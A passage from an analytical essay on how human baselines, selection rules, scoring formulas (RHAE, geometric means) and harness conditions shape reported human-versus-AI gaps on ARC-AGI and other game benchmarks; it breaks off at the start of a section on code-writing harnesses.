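The rule that at least two testers must solve a game doesn't guarantee that many people could.

Suppose a fraction *p* of the public can solve a game, and ten people try it independently. The chance that at least two of them succeed is

1 − (1 − *p*)^10 − 10*p*(1 − *p*)^9

where the two terms after the 1 are the chances that nobody succeeds and that exactly one person does. If one person in ten can solve the game, these chances are 35% and 39%, so the game passes about 26% of the time.

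| Share of people who can solve the game | Chance of passing with ten testers | Average solve rate in the tests it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 21% |
| 10% | 26% | 23% |
| 20% | 62% | 28% |
| 30% | 85% | 34% |
| 50% | 99% | 50% |

The last column shows that choosing games by their test results also inflates the recorded solve rates. A game that 10% of people can solve gets into the benchmark only if its testers do unusually well, so its recorded solve rate will be at least 20%. A new group of ten would probably do worse. Some of the ARC-AGI-3 games with two or three solvers may have got in this way, and the 42% success rate on the public games is probably a little too high for the same reason.

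A game is more likely to meet the bar for inclusion when more people test it. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that exactly ten people tried each game, but the public games had between 10 and 15 attempts each, except lp85, which had 54. With 14 testers, as on bp35, a game that 10% of people can solve passes 42% of the time. With 54, it almost always passes, although lp85 had 15 solvers and was unlikely to fail anyway. Games that failed could also be retested after their developers revised them. The revisions presumably made them easier, but retesting also gave a hard game another chance to pass by luck.

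The number of hard games that passed by luck depends on how many hard games the developers submitted. The Foundation tested 414 candidates and kept 135. It doesn't report how many of the rejected games failed because too few people solved them, and the 414 may include several versions of the same game. If most candidates were games that half the public could solve, lucky passes would be rare.

### The human average on ARC-AGI-2

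The same two-person rule produced a wider spread of "human" figures for ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark in the series. Its tasks are static puzzles rather than games. A test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each new grid is called a "test pair", and some tasks have more than one.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, describe sessions with 407 people who made 13,405 attempts at test pairs. At least two people solved every task that made it into the benchmark, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* page accordingly reports that humans have solved 100% of the tasks. The other published figures are much lower:

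| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 100% | Share of tasks that at least two people solved |
| 75% | Success rate of human attempts, averaged task by task |
| 66% | Share of attempted test pairs that people solved |
| 62% | The same share for all 13,405 attempts, including candidate tasks that were not kept |
| 60% | "Average human score", with no further explanation |
| 53% or lower | Estimate for the semi-private tasks used to rank models |

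The 60% comes from Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* page. The lowest figure comes from an analysis posted on LessWrong. Its author read the number of solvers off a chart in the paper and found that an average of about 4.8 people solved each semi-private task. ARC Prize said that about nine or ten people tried each task. Dividing 4.8 by nine and by ten gives 53% and 48%.

This estimate is probably too low, because fewer people seem to have tried each task. Chollet and colleagues report between two and ten, and 13,405 attempts at 1,848 candidate test pairs is about 7.3 per pair. Dividing 4.8 by 7.3 gives 66%. The *ARC-AGI-2* code repository also gives 66% as the human average on the public evaluation tasks, and Chollet and colleagues sorted tasks so that human accuracy on the public and semi-private sets would differ by no more than one percentage point. Around two thirds therefore seems more likely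 than around half. ARC Prize has since released the human data, so the figure could be counted directly.

Either way, the LessWrong analysis is right that 100% isn't the average person's score, and it may not be any person's score. How a model in the middle of the scale compares with people depends on which human figure is used. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on the semi-private tasks, which is level with the average person by the lowest estimate, well below the average person by the repository's figure, and about halfway to 100%.

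ARC-AGI-1 had the same ambiguity. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2025) collected attempts from over 1,700 people, who averaged 64% on the public evaluation tasks. The two people who tried the private tasks for ARC Prize had scored 97% and 98%. In late 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on the semi-private tasks, and 88% with far more computing power. Both scores were above the crowd's average and below those of the two testers. The comparison is rough because the three sets of tasks weren't equally hard, but the human figures differ enough that o3 could easily count as superhuman or subhuman depending on which one is used.

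### The case for using solvability

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that definition, a game that untrained people can learn belongs in the test whether 20% or 90% of them manage it in one sitting, so ARC Prize asks whether people can solve a task instead of how often they do. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, similarly argues that if ordinary people can handle a new task without instructions or tools, an AGI shouldn't need special help with it.

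An average also depends on how hard people try, and many ARC-AGI-3 participants gave up on a game early. A successful attempt is much easier to interpret than an average. The ARC-AGI-2 study also gives some support to the claim that the solvers were ordinary people. Chollet and colleagues found no clear, statistically significant relationship between performance and any background factor they recorded, including occupation and programming experience.

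These are good arguments for a rule about which games to include, but weaker ones for a human score of 100%, because different people earn the credit on different games. The ARC-AGI-3 score combines the results of nearly 500 people. Each participant could try only a small fraction of the 135 games in a 90-minute session, so the study can't show that any one person could finish them all.

Combining results also raises machine scores. In the 2020 competition on ARC-AGI-1, the best entry solved 20% of the private tasks, but Chollet and colleagues report that the teams together solved 49%, counting every task that at least one team solved. Comparing the combined score of a group of people with the score of a single model gives the people the same kind of advantage.

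momom2 goes further and calls the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the Foundation chose its measures to produce the result it wanted. That seems too harsh. The Foundation states its selection rule openly, and the models would have been far behind in March 2026 on any reasonable measure, since people finished 42% of their attempts on the public games even without credit for partial progress. But the headline figure does give readers the wrong idea of how easy the games are. The Decoder's launch article described them as games that humans "solve with ease", which is true of r11l and hardly true of a game that 2 of 14 people finished.

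### One professional tester and the world records

Before language models, the best-known human baseline in games came from one person. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2015) compared DQN, a program that learned from the pixels on the screen and the score, with a professional games tester on 49 games for the Atari 2600 console. The tester practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 rounds of up to five minutes each, with the sound off.

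Mnih and colleagues reported human-normalised scores, which place random play at 0% and the tester's average at 100%:

100 × (program's score − random score) / (tester's score − random score)

They counted 75% or more as "human-level", and DQN reached it on 29 of the 49 games. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), a blog post for a wider audience, compared DQN with "a professional human player". The person in the study tested games for a living and had spent about two hours on each one, but readers could easily take the phrase to mean someone who competes at these games.

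Other researchers kept the tester's scores as the standard, and better programs soon passed them. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, then found human world records for 58 of the 61 games they studied. On the scale where the tester scores 100%, the median record was about 4,400%, while the median for Rainbow, a strong successor to DQN, was about 200%.

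The two human scores can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose that in an invented game random play earns 100 points, the tester earns 1,100 and the record is 44,100. If random play counts as 0% and the tester as 100%, a program that earns 2,100 points scores 200%, and anyone using that baseline would call it superhuman. If the record counts as 100% instead, the same program scores 4.5%. Rainbow's published results were similar, with a median of 4.2% of the record and better-than-record scores on only two games.

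Time limits explain some of the gap between the programs and the human records. Record holders played for hours, while researchers usually stopped the programs after 30 minutes. But when Toromanoff and colleagues retested Rainbow under stricter rules, removing the time limit raised its median score only from 2.61% to 2.83% of the record. More time didn't fix Rainbow's other weaknesses. In some games, programs like it repeatedly collected a small reward and never went on to the rest of the game.

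By 2020, a program had beaten the usual human baseline on all 57 games of a standard Atari set, and its developers called it superhuman. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) disputed that label, arguing that such programs were still far from the world records, and proposed using those records as the baseline.

The records are better evidence of how high scores can go, but they don't represent general human ability well. They are the best results from everyone who tried to set one, and in a game that a skilled player can keep going almost indefinitely, they partly measure how long someone was willing to play. The tester's scores are closer to what a capable adult can do after an afternoon of practice, but there was only one tester, so nobody can tell how typical that adult was.

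## How much of the gap comes from the scoring formula?

Every gap between human and model scores depends on the formula that turns moves, levels or points into a percentage. Suppose a model completes one sixth of the levels in a set of games and takes three times as many actions as people do. The benchmark's builders could accurately report a score of 17% or 0.5%, depending on the formula.

### Subtracting the score of a random player

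To compute a human-normalised score for an Atari game, researchers subtract a random player's score from both the model's score and the human baseline, then divide the model's result by the human one. Random play earns points in many games, and the subtraction keeps a model from getting credit for them. This works well as long as people score far above random play.

A human-normalized score divides the model's margin over random play by the human baseline's margin, so it is unreliable when the human baseline is close to random play. Take two invented games in which random play earns 100 points. In the first, the human baseline is 1,100 and a model scores 600. In the second, the baseline is 120 and the model scores 110. The model's normalized score is 50% on both. If testing a few more people lowered both baselines by 10 points, that score would rise to 50.5% on the first game and 100% on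 the second. If the second baseline fell by another 10 points, the formula would divide by zero, and with any lower baseline a better model would get a worse score.

Games like the second one can also dominate an average. With a baseline of 110, a model that earned 300 points would score 2,000%, which would add 40 percentage points to its mean over 50 games. A median across games avoids this problem, but the score on the individual game is still close to meaningless.

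Neither ARC-AGI-3 nor AI GameStore subtracts a random player's score. This matters little in ARC-AGI-3, because a player gets nothing for an unfinished level and random play rarely finishes one. *ARC-AGI-3* gives random play a 1 in 355 chance of winning even the first level of the public game ls20. The omission could matter more in AI GameStore. Suppose the median person earns 200 points in a game, a random player 10 and a model 17. The model's score is 8.5% of the human one, but it has covered only 3.7% of the distance from the random player's score to the median person's. Scores for a random player would show how often this happens.

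### How RHAE works

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* describes Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE) as a calculation in three steps.

1. For each completed level, divide the human baseline's action count by the model's and square the result. The level score can't exceed 1.15, and an unfinished level scores 0.
2. For each game, take a weighted average of the level scores. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. The game score can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight.
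3. Average the game scores.

In symbols, if *h* is the human baseline and *a* the model's action count on level *l*, and the model completes the first *k* of *n* levels:

level score S_l = min(1.15, (h_l / a_l)²)

game score = the smaller of (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n) and (1·S_1 + 2·S_2 + … + k·S_k) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* caps the ratio h/a at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow a level score of 1.32. This is probably a slip. The paper's text gives 115% as the maximum, ARC Prize's software changelog records a cap of 115% on the level score, and *Workspace Optimization* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, describes the official scorer as applying the cap after squaring.

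The difference only affects models that play about as efficiently as people, or better. Suppose a model earns the maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game. On the last level, it can take up to 20% more actions than the baseline under the documented rule, or up to 68% more under the paper's equation, and still score 100% for the game. Under both versions, the limit in the second step prevents a model from making up for an unfinished level.

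The formula squares the ratio of human to model actions, so a model that finishes every level with twice as many actions as the human baseline scores (1/2)² = 25%, whereas a linear rule would give 50%. The formula also weights each level by its number. A player who matches the baseline on the first four levels of a six-level game and then gets stuck therefore scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 21 = 10/21, or about 48%, despite completing two thirds of the levels.

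If a paper reports how many levels a model finished, readers can separate the points lost to unfinished levels from those lost to extra actions. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) reports this for the public game wa30, which has nine levels. With a custom harness, GPT-5.4 finished seven levels and scored 49.77%. The maximum score for seven levels is 28/45, or 62.2%, so it lost about 38 points to unfinished levels and 12 to extra actions. GPT-5.5 finished four levels and scored 9.11%, losing about 78 points to unfinished levels and 13 to extra actions. On another game, tn36, GPT-5.5 finished every level and scored 74.98%, so it lost points only to extra actions.

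### One launch score, taken apart

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.5% on the 55 semi-private games. If each game had six levels, a model could get about that score by matching the human baseline on the first level of six games and completing no other levels. A model that completed only the first level of all 55 games, using three times as many actions as the human baseline, would get nearly the same score despite completing about nine times as many levels.

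The table takes the second model and adds the parts of the formula one at a time.

| Scoring rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Share of all levels completed | 16.7% |
| Later levels count for more | 4.8% |
| Credit also shrinks in proportion to extra actions | 1.6% |
| That reduction squared, as in RHAE | 0.5% |

The weights lower this score by more than the squaring does. The first level of a six-level game carries less than 5% of the weight and the last carries 29%. The Foundation gives the easy early levels less weight because players can sometimes pass them by luck, which is a good reason not to count them fully. If a third of the levels a model completed are tutorials, for example, the share of levels it completed overstates how good it is at the games.

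But the weights also make the score depend on how many levels the builders include. *Witness* (2026), a benchmark of puzzle games with twenty levels each, reports RHAE both for the first five levels and for all twenty. A model that matched the human reference on the first five levels and then failed would score 100% on the first measure and 7% on the second, since those five levels carry 15 of the 210 units of weight. *Witness* uses the five-level score as its headline result to emphasise performance on the introductory levels.

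### The case for squaring

The Foundation wants to measure how efficiently a system learns, so it penalises systems that rely on blind trial and error. It based the formula on "Success weighted by Path Length", a measure from robot navigation that rewards reaching a goal and taking a short route. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a linear rule would be too generous to inefficient play and would separate models close to human efficiency less clearly from those well below it.

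The table shows what squaring does to a completed level.

| Actions compared with the human baseline | Linear score | Squared score |
|---|---|---|
| Same number | 100% | 100% |
| 1.25 times | 80% | 64% |
| 1.5 times | 67% | 44% |
| 2 times | 50% | 25% |
| 4 times | 25% | 6% |
| 5 times | 20% | 4% |

The Foundation is right about models near the top of the table, where squaring widens the gaps. A model that takes 1.25 times as many actions as the human baseline leads one that takes 1.5 times as many by 13 points under the linear rule and by 20 points after squaring. Near the bottom, squaring narrows the gaps. The lead of a model at 4 times the baseline over one at 5 times shrinks from 5 points to about 2. The percentage-point gap between two models shrinks whenever both take more than twice as many actions as the baseline. The formula therefore suited later models but made the floor effect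 worse for the models that existed at launch.

Squaring can also change which model scores higher. Suppose model A finishes all six levels of a game with 2.5 times the human action count, while model B matches the human count on the first three levels and then gets stuck. Under the linear rule, A leads by 40% to 29%. After squaring, B leads by 29% to 16%. The choice of exponent is therefore partly a choice about what counts as good play. Someone who wants a system that eventually finishes the game would prefer A, whereas someone who cares about fast learning might prefer B.

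Another objection is that the official prompt tells models to win, but not to use as few actions as possible. A model that makes a few extra moves to check its theory therefore loses points while following its instructions. People got the same instruction, and their pay didn't depend on their action counts either, so this doesn't obviously favour them. But the score partly measures how cautious players are when nobody has asked them to limit their actions.

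### Putting people on the same scale

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, The Decoder pointed out that the human score of 100% and the model scores below 1% aren't on the same scale. The human score is a solvability rate, regardless of how many actions people used, while the model scores measure efficiency.

If the Foundation scored its human participants with RHAE, their average would be well below 100%. Suppose ten people try a level and five complete it, in 20, 30, 40, 60 and 80 actions. The baseline is 40. The five who complete the level score 115%, 115%, 100%, 44% and 25%, an average of 80%. The other five score zero, so the whole group averages 40%. Slow players lose a lot of credit, and fast players can't make up for it because their scores are capped.

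For five public games, ARC Prize lists how many levels each of the ten participants completed. These counts allow a rough check with real players, because a participant's RHAE score for a game can't exceed the completed levels' share of the game's total weight.

| Public game | Highest possible average score for the ten players |
|---|---|
| r11l | 100% |
| ar25 | 74% |
| vc33 | 71% |
| ft09 | 46% |
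| ka59 | 44% |

The average of the five ceilings is 67%. The true scores must be lower, because many players used more actions than the baseline. These games were also somewhat easier than the rest, since people finished 56% of their attempts, compared with 42% across all the public games. For one game, re86, the Foundation's chart labels each person's run with its RHAE score. The Foundation could do the same for the other 24 public games and publish the average, which would be a much better comparison for the models' scores than 100%.

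On the official leaderboard, the Foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level, so the paper's example of a model that takes 100 actions where people take 10 couldn't occur there. Every completed level therefore scores at least 4%. A linear rule could raise a model's total by a factor of five at most, and a rule that ignored efficiency could raise it by a factor of 25 at most. The best launch score of 0.5% could have become at most 2.5% under a linear rule, or 12.5% with full credit for every completed level.

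Those upper limits are generous, because the model would reach them only if it had used its whole allowance on every level it completed. They are still far below what people managed on the public games. People presumably do worse on the hidden games that the models played, but their average there would have to be very low for the gap to disappear.

### What the cap hides

The Foundation caps level scores because a model might find an exploit. In its example, people need 20 actions for a level and a model finds a way to finish in 2. Without a cap, that level would score 10,000% after squaring, and that one result would determine the score for the whole game.

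However, the cap also hides ordinary skill, because a model reaches it by using just 7% fewer actions than the baseline. On the 25 public games, *VISTA* reports a score of 100.00 for Claude Opus 5.0, which took 7,302 actions against 17,135 for the human reference. *Memento 3* (Zhao, Yu et al., 2026) reports 100.0 for an agent that used 44% of the human action count. A model that equalled the baseline on every level would get the same score. With no caps, Opus 5.0 would score about 550% if it had used the same share of the human action count on every level.

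The cap on scores doesn't affect the gap while models are behind, but once they catch up, researchers need another measure. *VISTA* gives total action counts alongside its RHAE scores, and *Witness* reports uncapped scores and a comparison with the fewest actions possible.

### AI GameStore's average

Each of AI GameStore's 100 games awards points in its own way, so the benchmark has no common unit like the action. Ying and colleagues divide a model's points by the human median for the same game and multiply by 100. They set results below 1 to 1 and results above 10,000 to 10,000. They then take the geometric mean of the 100 results, which is the hundredth root of their product.

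Each of the seven models played every game three times. The paper's main results give the best score as 8.5, but an appendix lists the top model, GPT-5.2, at 8.26 and the bottom one, Qwen-3-VL-32B, at 4.68. These scores are averages over games with very different results. The models got less than 1% of the human median on 30% to 40% of the games, and 10% to 30% of it on most of the others.

A hypothetical example shows how much the type of average matters when scores are split like this. Suppose a model scores 1 on 40 games and 30 on the other 60. The last column shows the result if the builders lower the floor from 1 to 0.1 and the scores on the 40 failed games drop to 0.1.

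| Type of average | Floor at 1 | Floor at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 30 | 30 |
| Arithmetic mean | 18.4 | 18.0 |
| Geometric mean | 7.7 | 3.1 |

People outscore the model by a factor of 3 in one cell of the table and by a factor of 32 in another, although the model's play is the same in every cell. The floor has such a large effect because the geometric mean depends on ratios. Going from 0.1% to 1% of the human score counts as much as going from 10% to 100%, even though a player at 0.1% and one at 1% have both basically failed. Some floor is necessary because a single zero would otherwise make the whole average zero, but there is no obvious reason to choose 1 over 0.1 or 5.

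By the same reasoning, if the models scored 0.1 or less on all the games they failed (30% to 40% of the total), a floor of 0.1 would have reduced the real headline figure from 8.5 to about 4. Some of those scores were probably between 0.1 and 1, which would make the drop smaller.

The geometric mean also lets a small gain on very low scores raise the average as much as a large gain on higher ones. In the invented case, doubling the score on the 40 failed games from 1 to 2 would raise the average from 7.7 to 10.2. To get the same increase from the other 60 games, the model would have to raise its score on each from 30 to 48. Most people would consider the second improvement much more impressive.

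#### Why not use a simpler average?

Ying and colleagues chose the geometric mean, following earlier work on large sets of video games, because scores relative to people can be extremely skewed. For example, a model that scored the maximum of 10,000 on one game and nothing on the other 99 would have an arithmetic mean of 100, equal to the median person. Its geometric mean would be 1.1, which describes its ability far better.

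The geometric mean has another advantage, which is easy to miss. When two models play the same games, the human medians cancel out of the ratio between their averages:

average of A / average of B = the geometric mean of (A's points / B's points) across the games

So apart from the effects of the floor and the upper limit, choosing stronger or weaker human players would change every model's distance from people but not the order of the models. With an arithmetic mean, the order could change too. If the human median on one game were ten times lower, the models' scores on that game would be ten times higher, and the model that did best on it could move up the ranking.

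A median over games is barely affected by the floor and isn't affected by extreme scores, but it also doesn't reflect changes outside the middle of the list. In the invented case, the model could improve from 1 to 25 on all 40 failed games without changing its median. Reporting the median, the geometric mean and the share of failed games together would be best, since all three come from the same data.

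The AI GameStore paper reports a median of 12.40 and a geometric mean of 8.99 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 10.70 and 6.71 for GPT-5.2. The table describes these as results for all 100 games, but its geometric means are identical to those given elsewhere for the ten public games, so the medians probably come from those ten as well. Ranking by median instead of geometric mean swaps Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the error margins are too wide for this to matter.

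The published medians are more informative about the claim in the paper's abstract that the best models scored less than 10% of the human average on most games. The claim may be true of the full set, but a geometric mean below 10 doesn't establish it, since the invented model scores 30 on most of its games and still has a geometric mean of 7.7. If the published medians describe the ten public games, the two leading models scored above 10 on about half of them.

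#### Averages over a few games

Ying and colleagues also group the games by the main ability each one requires. Models averaged 15.5 on the 17 games that mostly test visual processing, 8.3 on games of timing and coordination, 3.6 on the four games that mostly test planning, and 3.4 on the one game that mostly tests social reasoning. Models also scored lower on games that required more abilities at once.

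The recordings suggest that planning and learning were real weaknesses. In the game based on Water Sort, GPT-5.2 kept trying to pour liquid onto a different colour, which the rules forbid. People made the same mistake early on and then stopped. But one low score can sharply reduce the average for a small group of games. If a model scores 30 on each of four games, its geometric mean is 30, but if one of those scores drops to the floor of 1, the mean falls to 13. The low average for planning might therefore reflect a general weakness or just one or two games on which the models made no progress.

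### Comparisons that survive a change of formula

If one model does at least as well as another on every level of every game, any sensible formula will put it first or leave the two tied. When each model is better at some games, the order can depend on the formula, as with models A and B above. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 on both games finished (15 to 8, out of 25) and RHAE (58.12% to 41.29%), so its lead is fairly robust to the choice of formula, even though GPT-5.4 did better on some individual games. The size of the lead depends more on the formula, since GPT-5.5 finished nearly twice as many games but its RHAE was only 1.4 times as high.

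The human lead in early 2026 also holds up under other scoring formulas. On ARC-AGI-3, models would have trailed people under a linear rule or with no efficiency penalty. On AI GameStore, the models scored well below the median person on most games, and no reasonable way of averaging the scores would put them at human level. Claims about the size of the lead, such as "people are twelve times better", are much weaker because the size depends as much on the formula as on the models.

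Scores near 100% on ARC-AGI-3 also depend little on the formula. A model that matches the human baseline on every level scores 100% with or without squaring, whatever the weights. The formula matters most for models with low or middling scores.

Scores from different dates are comparable only if the formula and the games stayed the same. *Workspace Optimization* notes that ARC Prize republished fifteen game versions on the same day in April 2026 that it changed the baseline and the cap. A higher score after that date could come from a better model, different games or more lenient scoring.

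Comparisons between benchmarks are the least reliable. Scores of 8.5% on AI GameStore and 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 don't show that models were closer to people on AI GameStore, because the two benchmarks use different formulas. The table applies both formulas to two invented models, as if action efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 and points on AI GameStore were the same kind of success.

| Invented model | ARC-AGI-3 formula | AI GameStore formula |
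|---|---|---|
| Does 30% as well as people on every game | 9 | 30 |
| Matches people on half the games and fails the rest completely | 50 | 10 |

The second model scores far higher on ARC-AGI-3 because squaring heavily penalizes a model that is mediocre on every game. The first scores far higher on AI GameStore because a geometric mean heavily penalizes a model that fails some games completely. The difference between 0.5% and 8.5% therefore gives little indication of which set of games was harder for models.

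## How much of the gap comes from the conditions of play?

GPT-5.6 Sol has scored 13%, 38% and 99% on the same 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games with the same scoring formula. The scores differed because each run used a different harness. The people who set the human baseline played under conditions that didn't exactly match any of the three setups, so some of the gap between people and models comes from the difference in conditions.

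This problem is older than language models. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reviewed contests between people and machines, from backgammon to the video game Dota 2, and listed seven kinds of fairness. The table applies that list to ARC-AGI-3.

| Kind of fairness | People in the testing centre | Models in the official harness |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A coloured picture on a screen | A text grid of colour codes |
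| Output | Keys and clicks | The same actions, written as text |
| Experience | No earlier play of the game | None with hidden games, possibly some with public ones |
| Knowledge | No guides or notes | Whatever the training data contained |
| Computation | One brain, for 20 to 30 minutes per game | No fixed thinking time, often at high cost |
| Psychology | Boredom, nerves and tiredness | No obvious equivalent |
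| Common sense | A lifetime of handling objects and playing games | Whatever the model learned from text and images |

Differences like these are easily mistaken for differences in skill. Google DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar beat two professional players in private matches, where it could see the whole map at once, except for areas the game hides. Its developers then made it move a camera around the map, as people have to, and it lost a live match to one of the same professionals. The wider view may have helped AlphaStar win the earlier matches, but a single loss isn't enough to establish that.

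Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest would need an artificial player that was essentially a flesh-and-blood human. They are probably right, but researchers can still learn a lot by changing one condition for the same model and measuring how much its score changes. On ARC-AGI-3, some of the largest score changes came from memory, which isn't a separate entry in the list.

### Memory between moves

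The official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning, which the model does before writing a reply, after each action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but it had to work out the game almost from scratch on every move.

The harness also deleted the oldest turns once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold only about 40 frames. The human baseline on the public games averages about 94 actions per level. A model that took as many actions as the human baseline would lose the beginning of an average level before it was halfway through.

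OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of changing both of these settings. OpenAI kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and replaced deletion with "compaction", in which a summary replaces the older part of the conversation when the conversation gets too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. It spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to reinterpret the game. OpenAI doesn't give separate scores for the two settings, so it's unclear which mattered more.

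OpenAI also estimates from the Foundation's gameplay logs that the average human tester would score 48%. By that estimate, the two settings reduce the gap between the model and the average tester from 35 points to 10. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but 48% is consistent with the 67% ceiling calculated above for five of these games.

Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games, so it isn't comparable with its official score of 7.8%, which comes from the semi-private games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* makes a similar comparison between Sol's 38.3% and Claude Opus 5's official 30.2%. *VISTA* reports that Opus 5 scored 40.68% on the public games with the official harness, slightly more than Sol scored even after OpenAI changed the settings.

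ARC Prize's paper says the hidden games are harder than the public ones, but its current testing policy says the public games are harder and that ARC Prize expects higher scores on the semi-private ones. With the official harness, Sol and Opus 5 both did worse on the semi-private games than on the public ones, which fits the paper better.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the model's visible replies. The Provider Adapter uses the model developer's own features for managing long conversations. For Astra, it preserved the hidden reasoning and used compaction.

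| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in their columns but come from different effort levels. When effort is equal, the Provider Adapter's lead ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra did better with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. Constantin also warns against the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

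Oddly, Astra did worse in the Standard harness with low reasoning effort than with none. This may be because a model with no private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, some of that thinking would move into the private reasoning, which the harness deletes.

The top row also suggests that something besides preserving hidden reasoning contributes to the gain. With reasoning effort set to none, there should be little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, but the Provider Adapter still added more than 60 points. Compaction may account for much of this, but the harnesses differ in other ways too. *When the harness decides success* (2026), which tests the differences in stages with Gemini 3.8 Flash, reports that the Standard harness, unlike the Provider Adapter, prompts the model to take notes.

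The Provider Adapter is closer to a person's ordinary memory than the Standard harness is. Someone playing a puzzle game remembers what they were trying to do a few seconds ago. After half an hour, they have forgotten most individual moves but still know the rules they worked out. To match the Standard harness, the testers would have had to erase the person's thoughts after every move and leave them with a transcript of their moves and spoken remarks, with the oldest pages missing.

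The conditions for people and models don't match perfectly, and some of the differences favour the model. A model can have the exact contents of dozens of past frames in its context until a summary replaces them, whereas no one in the testing centre could have remembered the colours of all 4,096 cells from ten moves earlier.

### Seeing the game

People saw ARC-AGI-3 as images, while models in the official harness read it as text. VISTA gives the model images too, and stores every past frame so that the model can call it up and enlarge it. Its developers started from the official harness with GPT-5.6 Sol and changed one part after another. The last column of the table compares each step with the conditions people played under.

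| Change, added to those above it | Score on the public games | Did people have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness with text grids | 13.33 | No, they saw pictures |
| Images instead of text | 47.32 | Yes |
| More actions and time allowed | 51.66 | Partly: limited time, but no action limit |
| One continuous conversation, with compaction | 65.82 | Yes, as ordinary memory |
| Two files for notes, and advice on using them | 70.05 | No |
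| All past frames stored, with tools to inspect them | 94.10 | No |
| Exact colour values of chosen pixels | 99.00 | No |

The setup in the fourth row is probably the closest to the conditions people played under. The model receives images and remembers the game, but has no scratch pad and can't replay earlier frames. ARC Prize confirms that its human testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter. Sol scored about 66% in this setup, well above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester. So Sol may already have been better at the public games than the average person in the study in the summer of 2026, when it scored 13% on them with the official harness.

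Sol compares less favorably with the official baseline of 100%, which it trailed by 87 points. The gap shrank by about 52 points when Sol played under conditions roughly like those people had. Most of the rest disappeared only when Sol got tools that people lacked.

Both comparisons depend on public games, and the models in the VISTA study came out after those games did. The study can't rule out that the games were in the training data, which would give the models an advantage that people arriving at the testing centre don't have. Earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks probably did end up in training data. *ARC-AGI-3* describes Gemini 3 Deep Think reasoning with the right colours for ARC's number codes, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colours.

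Switching from text to images added 34 points, but when the VISTA team put text grids back into the finished harness, the score stayed about the same. The 34-point gain therefore isn't strong evidence that perception was the main problem. The value of an improvement depends on what the harness already has, and a model that can look up any past frame may be able to manage with text.

Some of the 34 points may also have come from a longer memory of the game. A text grid takes about 4,000 tokens (the units a model processes), and an image only about 308. If images use less of the space the official harness allows, the model can see more of its own history before the harness starts deleting turns.

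Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, makes the stronger claim that perception rather than planning governs performance on ARC-AGI-3. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of the public game ls20 in several forms. With a grid of numbers, the model used 200 to 300 actions and failed. It needed 12 to 24 actions with an image, 12 with an image and a description of the scene, and 6 when it could also write code. People needed about 10.

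These differences are large, but they come from a single trial on one easy level. In another attempt with the number grid, the model might have found the solution early by chance. Banwait acknowledges the small sample and presents the trial as a diagnosis of one kind of failure. The last improvement, from 12 actions to 6, also came from code, which helps with planning as much as with perception.

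Banwait's larger runs give the claim less support. They used Sarbloh, an agent in which ordinary software turns each frame into a written briefing about the objects and their positions. On the public games, Sarbloh reached 59.4% efficiency without the briefing and 63.5% with it, and some of that 4-point gain could be chance. Sarbloh later scored 16.53 on hidden games in a competition that allowed each entry one graphics processor and nine hours, far above an early winner's 1.21. But the two entries differed in much more than perception, including the model.

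Perception clearly matters in some setups, but the available experiments don't show that it matters more than memory. The two are hard to separate in these experiments because presenting the game clumsily also fills up the model's memory.

### Writing code to understand a game

Other harnesses let the model write programs. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, describe one in which the model states its theory of the game as code. It then works in a loop:

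1. The model writes a program that predicts what each action will do.
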